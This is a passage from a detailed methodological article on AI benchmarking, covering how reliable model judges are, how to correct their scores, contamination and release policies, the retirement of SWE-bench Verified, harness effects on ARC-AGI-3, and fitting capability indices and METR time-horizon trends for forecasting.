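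The five-point gap is larger than it looks because graders would often agree by chance. Suppose experts prefer the model's work in 40% of comparisons, prefer the human's in 50% and call 10% ties. Two people who graded at random in those proportions would agree 51% of the time. On kappa's scale, the experts would score about 0.4 and the automatic grader about 0.3, which is a quarter less agreement beyond chance. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable here because the grades are ordered, but weighted versions of kappa account for the order.

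Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so grading becomes less reliable as models approach the level that forecasters care about. The automatic grader also agreed less with the experts when it judged strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own output. A company that grades its new model with one of its older models could therefore mismeasure its progress.

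The automatic grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for example because it had no internet access or could run only Python. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend grading by human experts and offer the automatic grader only as a cheaper approximation.

### Choosing a judge when several grades are defensible

The usual way to check a model judge is to ask several people for one grade per answer, take the majority grade and see how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method can select the wrong judge when more than one grade is reasonable.

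Suppose ten people grade the "for nothing" answer and five accept it. Five may firmly support it and five firmly oppose it, or all ten may think either grade is reasonable and have picked one because the form required it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single grades cannot distinguish these cases unless the form includes an option for people who find both grades reasonable. A judge that views the answer exactly as people do could also look inaccurate if it accepts when undecided and they reject.

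They compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with eight models as judges. In one task, which asked whether online comments were toxic, the usual method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. When they accounted for every rating that people considered reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

Graders should therefore be able to say that an answer could reasonably be graded right or wrong. The tester can then count such answers as wrong, which gives a *strict* score, or as right, which gives a *lenient* one.

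### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct the overall score without finding the individual errors. The judge's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity*, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is *θ*, the expected observed score is

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

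Rearranging gives the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Take a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so that *s* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.90. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the observed score is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78%. For one that is right 95% of the time, it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 90.75%. A real gain of 15 points looks like 12.75. The inverse formula recovers the true figures:

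$$\frac{0.78 - 0.10}{0.85} = 0.80, \qquad \frac{0.9075 - 0.10}{0.85} = 0.95$$

This judge shrinks every difference in accuracy to 85% of its true size. It overstates accuracy below about 67% and understates it above that. Its errors also cap the score, as wrong answer keys do, in this case at about 95%.

Changing the judge partway through a series can make scores jump even when the system has not changed. If a better judge accepts 99% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the system with 95% accuracy scores 94.15% instead of 90.75%, a rise of 3.4 points.

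In practice, the tester has to estimate *s* and *c* from a sample that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. With *n* test answers and a human-graded sample containing *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones, the approximate standard error of the corrected score is

$$SE = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 c(1-c)}{m_0}}$$

Suppose the judge marks 78% of 1,000 answers correct, and the tester has estimated its error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The corrected score is 80%, with a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. The raw score's margin would be only 2.6 points, but it would leave out any error in the judge's verdicts.

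In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of right answers, so grading more right answers would reduce it most. Lee and colleagues suggest grading about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Wrong answers become scarce as systems improve. At 95% accuracy, a tester would have to grade about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

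The formula also requires a true grade for every answer. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some rule has already resolved their disagreements. The correction therefore doesn't determine how to grade "for nothing".

### When the judge makes different mistakes on different systems

Wrong answers from a weaker system can make up for a shortage only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the rates differ.

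Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges got the order wrong:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |

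The correction made the error worse because both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The value of *s* + *c* − 1, which is 0 when a judge does no better than chance, was 0.38 and 0.53 with the two judges for Qwen, but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma.

Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the result was too uncertain to use. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% range ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts with a model's accuracy on a human-graded sample of its own answers. It then adjusts this by the difference between the judge's score on the whole test and its score on the sample, giving the adjustment little weight if the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true lead.

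Fiedler recommends grading a separate sample for each model and publishing the judge's error rates on each sample. If those rates are high or differ widely between models, the tester should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most convenient result. A forecaster should be especially careful when a new kind of model arrives, because the judge's old error rates are least likely to apply then.

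### A grading procedure

These results suggest a procedure for a public test with open answers:

1. Write the rubric before seeing any system's answers, and include a "debatable" grade. Try it on answers that people have invented, including wrong answers that resemble the key. If real answers later expose a gap, change the rule and regrade every system.
2. Hide who wrote each answer. Kamalloo and colleagues mixed the recorded answers in with the systems' answers, so graders didn't know which came from the key. Removing names may not be enough. GDPval's graders may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.
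3. Have two people grade each answer independently, and bring in a third when they disagree. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, two graders disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers. If all three choose different grades, record the answer as debatable.
4. If a model will grade the full test, have people grade a random sample of answers from every system. Use it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and publish the raw and corrected scores with their margins of error.
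5. Freeze the judge. Record the exact version of the model, the prompt, the settings and the program that extracts the grade. Haas and colleagues, for example, name the dated release of GPT-4.1 that they used. Publish how many verdicts the program could not read and what it did with them. If the test compares pairs of answers, run each pair in both orders.
6. Save every answer. Companies withdraw old models, so the judge will eventually need replacing, and the tester can then regrade the earlier systems with the new one.
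7. Publish both the strict and the lenient score. The correction needs separate error rates for each, because a judge that accepts a debatable answer is wrong under strict marking and right under lenient marking.

The two scores can also show what kind of progress a system has made. Suppose a model scores 80% under strict marking and 90% under lenient marking, and its successor scores 88% and 90%. The successor gives fewer debatable answers but is clearly wrong just as often.

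## Publishing the test and keeping it usable

Designers must decide how much of a test to publish. Publishing everything lets outsiders find mistakes. In February 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended a programming test called SWE-bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of every task in the set, which judged 15–24% of them unsolvable. OpenAI took more than four months to reach a similar conclusion.

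But public items end up in training data, and a well-known public test gives developers a target. When METR first paid outsiders to write tasks for AI agents, it asked them to keep tasks and solutions off the public web and to turn off any setting that let AI companies train on their drafts. A task worth $3,000 could earn $4,500 if it met further criteria, including that models were unlikely to have memorised it. METR also warned that a task that seems new to current models can still appear in the training data of later ones.

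### Five release policies

The simplest policy is to release every item and answer. Anyone can then rerun the test, and at first the scores are easy to compare. But models trained later may have seen the answers, and no one can tell from a score how much that helped. Comparisons between old and new models therefore become less reliable as copies of the test spread.

A second policy is to publish a sample of the tasks and hold the rest back. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, divides its tasks into three groups. Anyone can use the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which it has to send to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to delete the data afterwards. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private tasks, which ARC Prize uses for a competition. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on the two unpublished groups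 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Held-out items keep scores comparable as long as they stay secret. But each test of a commercial model exposes them, and ARC Prize gives this as one reason for not testing every model. Outsiders also can't check the hidden answers, so they have to trust the organisers to find errors.

Designers can also publish the questions and lock the solutions in a password-protected file. Programs that collect web pages then get only scrambled text, which prevents accidental training on the solutions, and auditors with the password can still read them. This doesn't stop someone from reposting the solutions, or a developer from working out answers to the public questions and training on those. Keeping the same items lets readers compare scores from year to year, but a leak can make that comparison invalid without anyone noticing.

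Writing new items each season makes it less likely that models have trained on them. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original, but the flaws were old enough to have been in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a second version built only from flaws of the previous three months. Seasonal items work well for comparing models tested at the same time, but scores from different seasons are hard to compare unless testers run the old models again.

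Unsolved problems avoid much of the conflict, because nobody has an answer to leak. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, the mathematician who contributes a problem also writes its checking program, according to Burnham on Epoch AI's podcast. Designers could publish both the problem and the program, since knowing how to check a solution doesn't usually reveal how to find one. However, Burnham says the hard part is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. A forecaster can track which problems AI solves and when, but the problems vary too much in difficulty for the number solved to be a steady measure.

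### Detecting contamination

Designers can put a *canary string*, a long random code, in every file of a test. Developers who want to avoid training on the test can then remove any document containing the code from their training data. Testers can give a finished model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. If the model completes it, the model was almost certainly trained on a document containing the code. A model may also fail this check but still have learned the answers from a copy of the test without the code.

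Another method is to write *twin items*, new questions that match the old ones in form and difficulty. Suppose a new model scores 90% on 200 old items and 80% on 200 twins. The twins may simply be harder, so the tester also tries a reference model whose training ended before the old items appeared. If it scores 62% and 58%, the estimated effect of contamination is

$$(90 - 80) - (62 - 58) = 6 \text{ points}$$

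With 200 items of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so this result could easily be chance. With 2,000 of each, the margin would be just under 4 points. The method also assumes that the twins are harder by the same number of points for both models, which is less likely when the models' scores are far apart.

If each test item has a publication date, testers can compare a model's results on items published before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop at the cutoff suggests contamination, whereas a gradual decline may only mean that the tasks have become harder.

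ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. An unusually high public score is the familiar warning sign, but ARC Prize also worries about a shrinking gap, because it can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. The gap also shrinks when a model approaches 100% on both sets, so it is least informative for the strongest models.

The expected gap between public and semi-private scores depends on the test. On ARC-AGI-3, the collection of video games without instructions, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so a model should score lower on the public games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official ranking. There are only 25 public games, each worth 4 percentage points, so luck on one or two of them could explain the difference.

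### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became one of the most widely reported tests of AI programming, but OpenAI stopped using it after 18 months. Its tasks come from the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, which took bugs and their fixes from 12 public software projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug. Hidden tests then check whether the model has fixed the bug without breaking anything else.

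Many of the original tasks were unfair. One was based on a report that a program ignored a setting called "copy". Its hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers later chose in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI rejected it if any of them raised a serious objection. This ruled out 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. The new test had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on the tasks.

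Developers began to quote the score whenever they released a leading model, but their scores did not always measure the same thing. The official ranking included systems that made several attempts and reviewed their own work, so SWE-bench added a separate ranking for comparing the models themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports scores for only the 484 of the 500 tasks that work reliably on Epoch AI's computers. A system that solves 400 of those scores 82.6%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 80.0% to 83.2%.

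The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. If nobody could solve those 82 from the information given, the highest honest score on the whole test would be 83.6%. The best system was already within three points of that, so the slowdown was poor evidence that AI programming had stopped improving.

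OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks, together worth 6.2 points, that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new option called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. This knowledge made up for a missing instruction, although a programmer could properly use such knowledge at work.

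In a broader check, the company then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details they could have known only from training. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Because GPT-5 had been given the official solution, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given little more than the task's identification number.

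This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, and it makes OpenAI's conclusion that gains increasingly reflect exposure to the test plausible. But OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model remembered or how many points memory added, so nobody can use the study to correct an old score. Faulty tasks and contamination also make each other worse. When a hidden test requires something the description leaves out, remembering the original repair may be the only way to pass.

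OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its check had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even if the best system solved every sound task, it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

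The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models also passed by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. They did this during the test, so filtering the training data would not have prevented it. The organisers would have had to remove the later changes from the copy of the project that each model received. Forecasters who had switched to SWE-bench Pro in February on OpenAI's advice now needed a third test.

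### What to record about each run

Testers should publish enough about each run for someone else to repeat it:

- *Model version*, with its date and reasoning setting. A name such as "GPT-6" can cover several models, each with several settings.
- *Prompt and harness*. The *harness* is the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its actions. GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller edition of SWE-bench, depending on the harness, as OpenAI noted in 2024.
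- *Tools*, such as web search or the ability to run code. ARC Prize does not allow web search, partly because a model's searches could leak the semi-private tasks.
- *Attempts*. A system that solves each task half the time would score about 50% with one attempt, but about 75% if it could try twice and count the better result. The tester should also say how many complete runs the published score is based on.
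- *Token budget*. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, so a limit on tokens limits how long they can work. In early trials of MirrorCode, a test in which AI rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, the best systems failed the hardest tasks with up to about a billion tokens. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the test at Epoch AI, guessed that they would succeed with more.
- *Cost*, including failed runs. If a system needs $20,000 to reach a score, few outsiders can check the result.
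- *Test version and items*, including any that the tester left out.

Costa's checklist of test conditions includes many of the same items. ARC Prize publishes a configuration file for each model, listing the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 it also publishes the model's answers, the time and cost, and the score on each public task.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

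The harness has had an especially large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. The official harness gave every company's model the same simple interface. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI's researchers looked at how it had played and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It could still see past moves and brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

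OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

ARC Prize replied that common settings kept the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize was reporting two results, one using a *standard* harness and one using a *provider adapter*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also lets the model use memory features its developer designed. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for the November model.

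| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The headline comparison in September showed a rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, or 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness the rise was 55 points, which is still a very large gain in two months, but about two-fifths of the headline rise came from the change of harness. The mistake is easy to make because the table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model.

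The adapter raised the score more than extra reasoning did. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning turned off, and 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run, but both were well above the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

ARC Prize's policy is to publish a single run, which makes small differences hard to interpret. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little reasoning. A little reasoning may lower the score, but it would take repeated runs to find out.

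Both harnesses are reasonable. The adapter is closer to how people use the model, and people playing the games can also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness treats every company alike, although its score depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself. The standard score is now more useful for forecasting because it still has room to rise. It rose 7.6 points between September and November, while the adapted score could gain only a tenth of a point.

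### Repairing a test without losing the trend

Organisers eventually have to correct or replace some of a benchmark's tasks, so every published score should carry a version number. OpenAI did this when it launched GPT-6 Astra, labelling one mathematics result "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" and a programming result "Terminal-Bench 4.0". A useful convention would be to change the number after the point when correcting a few answers, and the number before it when replacing enough tasks to make old scores hard to compare.

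Keeping some items unchanged helps to show how much of a rise comes from the new version. Suppose organisers replace 200 of a test's 500 items. Model A took version 1, and a later model, B, takes version 2:

| | Model A, version 1 | Model B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 shared items | 72% | 75% |
| 200 other items | 67% | 82.5% |
| Whole test | 70% | 78% |

The overall score rises by 8 points, but B is only 3 points better on the items that both models took. Most of the rise probably came from easier replacement items. If the tester knows only the two percentages, the 3-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Results for each item would usually narrow that margin, which is another reason to publish them.

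The shared items should cover the same subjects and the full range of difficulty as the rest of the test. If organisers keep only the easy ones, strong models will score nearly 100% on them in both versions, and the comparison won't show any improvement. Shared items are the oldest in the test, so they have had the most time to leak. Organisers should keep some of them in the held-out set and check whether comparing the versions gives the same result on the public shared items as on the held-out ones.

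Running the same systems on both versions also links their results. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's test of how long a task AI agents can complete. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3-fold on the new one, so multiplying old results by a constant would not convert them correctly.

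## Turning scores into a trend

A score is only an estimate, even on a fixed version of a test, because the designer could have chosen different items. Forecasters have to account for this uncertainty before they fit a trend. They also need a suitable scale, because a trend line fitted to percentages can go above 100.

### Sampling error

Suppose a system gets 180 of 200 independent items right. The standard error of its 90% score is

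$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 4 points, either way. The system's accuracy on all the items the designer might have written is therefore probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin would take 800 items.

Comparisons are more precise when two systems answer the same items. Suppose a newer system scores 93% on those 200 items, gaining eight that the older one missed and losing two that it got right. The 3-point gain has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, compared with 5.5 if the systems had answered separate sets of 200. The gain is still slightly too small to show that the newer system is better.

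Items often come in groups, which widens the margin. A reader who misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it. If the 200 items were ten questions on each of 20 passages, and answers about the same passage had a correlation of 0.2, they would give only about as much information as 71 independent items. The margin on the 90% score would be 7 points.

Running every item several times helps less than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, most of which each system had tried several times. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts by one system at one task would have been all passes or all failures. The real figure was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore give a tester much less information than single attempts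 at eight different tasks. METR allows for this by repeatedly drawing task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and recalculating its result each time to see how much it varies.

### Why percentages don't extrapolate

A straight line through rising percentages eventually passes 100%. The S-curve that related success to ability *a* and difficulty *d* offers a better scale, because rearranging it gives

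$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - d$$

The left-hand side is the *log odds* of success. It has no upper limit, and if the curve is right, it rises by one unit for each unit of ability. Log odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%.

Log odds are hard to measure near the top of a test. A rise from 98% to 99% adds about as much to the log odds as a rise from 50% to 67%, but on a 200-item test it takes only two more right answers. Errors in the answer key also matter more there. If 6% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores only 94%, which limits its log odds to about 2.75. A trend covering several years therefore usually needs more than one test.

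### Building a capability index

Tests can share a scale if some systems have taken more than one of them. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. Its log odds are 2 and −1, so the hard test is three units harder. Model Y has taken only the easy test and scored 50%, while model Z has taken only the hard one and scored 73%. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the abilities are 0 for Y, 2 for X and 4 for Z. Y and Z have never taken the same test, but the scale predicts that Z would score 98% on the easy test and Y would score 5% on the hard one.

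For Epoch AI's "Rosetta Stone", Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the capability of model *m* and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope *α* is lower for a benchmark whose items vary more in difficulty. A program looks for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues kept only models with results on more than three benchmarks, so that there was enough overlap to link the tests.

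The data don't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling both and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The numbers mean little by themselves, but they can be compared. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between the two.

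The best models gain 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise isn't built into it. But a single number hides specialisation. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A company that concentrated on programming could therefore rank higher or lower depending on how many programming tests the index included.

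The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. When every model scores near zero, a very hard test can't be distinguished from an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Epoch AI has since moved its public index to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

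### Fitting a time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces the arbitrary unit with human working time. Kwa and colleagues define it as the task length that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For the other tasks, METR relies mainly on expert estimates.

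The fitted curve has the same form as before, with the logarithm of a task's human time *t* as its difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon *h* as the system's ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. The value of *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A small invented example shows how to find *h*. Suppose a system attempts four equal groups of tasks:

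| Human time | Success rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 2.94 |
| 16 minutes | 85% | 1.73 |
| 64 minutes | 60% | 0.41 |
| 256 minutes | 30% | −0.85 |

Each group is two doublings longer than the one before. The best straight line through the log odds falls by 0.635 for each doubling and has a height of 1.06 at 32 minutes, the middle of the range on a log scale. It reaches 0, where success is 50%, after another 1.06 / 0.635 doublings:

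$$h = 32 \times 2^{1.06/0.635} \approx 102 \text{ minutes}$$

The same line reaches 80% success at about 22 minutes. METR uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. That method gives almost the same horizon here.

A 102-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to each task, who can take much longer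 than those who know the project.

The choice of curve can matter a lot. In a March note, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed very short tasks. Changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered that horizon to 9 hours. The curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for those failures, so it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

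Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR found that forcing every system's curve to have the same slope gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit, so at least some of the variation in slopes was probably noise. It had also just corrected a penalty term that made the curves too shallow, and the correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. These changes are large, but they mostly fall within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

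### From doubling times to forecasts

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that set a record when they came out. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every *T* months, its growth over a year is

$$\text{yearly growth} = 2^{12/T}$$

A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10-fold. After one year, a 12-hour horizon would be about 39 hours at the slower rate and 121 hours at the faster one.

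Which rate to use depends on the models in the fit and the version of the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares its original suite of 170 tasks with the expanded suite of 228 that replaced it in January 2026. Its doubling times imply the following growth rates:

| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Yearly growth | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
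| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run rates are similar partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. Epoch AI concluded that progress has sped up, based on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. If that is right, the rates since 2024 are the most relevant, but they are based on the fewest models.

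Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time. For models since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time on version 1.1 is 107 to 161 days, or 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold growth a year. Over two years, the range widens to between 23-fold and 113-fold, before allowing for error in the starting point.

Errors in the human times mostly affect the level of the trend. If people took twice as long on every task as a true expert would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation it tried. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would move the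 predicted date for reaching a given horizon by about five months.

The slope would also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because their fast work would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for everyone else. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

### Linking versions and joining records

The change from version 1.0 to version 1.1 made recent growth look faster. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 release fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore rose from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed. METR also moved to new testing software, but its comparisons suggest that the task changes had much more effect.

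Costa's link between the two versions, which turns each doubling on the old one into a rise of about 2.3-fold on the new one, is

$$\log_2 h_{1.1} = \text{constant} + 1.206\,\log_2 h_{1.0}$$

The slope's 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390 only just excludes 1, the value at which a doubling on the old tasks would also be a doubling on the new ones. Leaving out one of the seven systems at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Dividing the old 165-day doubling time by the estimated slope of 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found with the new tasks. The change of tasks can therefore explain most of the drop from 165 to 131 days, so forecasters shouldn't treat that drop as evidence that AI progress has sped up.

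The link was one part of a wider audit that Costa carried out alone, using a selected sample of 62 AI systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa had hoped to forecast capability from training compute, which requires measures of both for the same system. Compute estimates were available for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate the compute for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all the closed models from 2026 in the sample.

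These seven measurements are different from the seven in the version link, and they are too few for a dependable forecast. They come from a narrow period, and more than compute changed from one system to the next. Fitting a line through them could overstate the effect of compute by including improvements that came from better algorithms or training data.

The audit exaggerates the shortage of METR horizons for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It has none for its 35 open-weight models, but Costa used only METR's version 1.1 results. METR had measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, before it introduced that version. Including the older results could have increased the overlap, but would have mixed two versions.

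Most of the evidence also comes from one source, METR's version 1.1, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. Those 52 results share tasks, human times and a fitting method, so they can't confirm one another as 52 separate studies could. The exact share reflects what Costa chose to collect, but forecasters do rely heavily on METR.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the longest tasks in a suite limit the horizon it can measure. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. Only five of the 228 tasks were estimated to take 16 hours or more.

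With so few long tasks, one result can change the horizon substantially. Suppose a system solves two of five 16-hour tasks. Solving a third would raise its success rate from 40% to 60%, or by 0.81 in log odds. If log odds fall by 0.635 each time task length doubles, as in the worked example, the horizon estimated from those five tasks alone would become 2.4 times as long. Including shorter tasks in the fit makes the estimate less sensitive to one result, but they provide little evidence about where a very strong system starts to fail.

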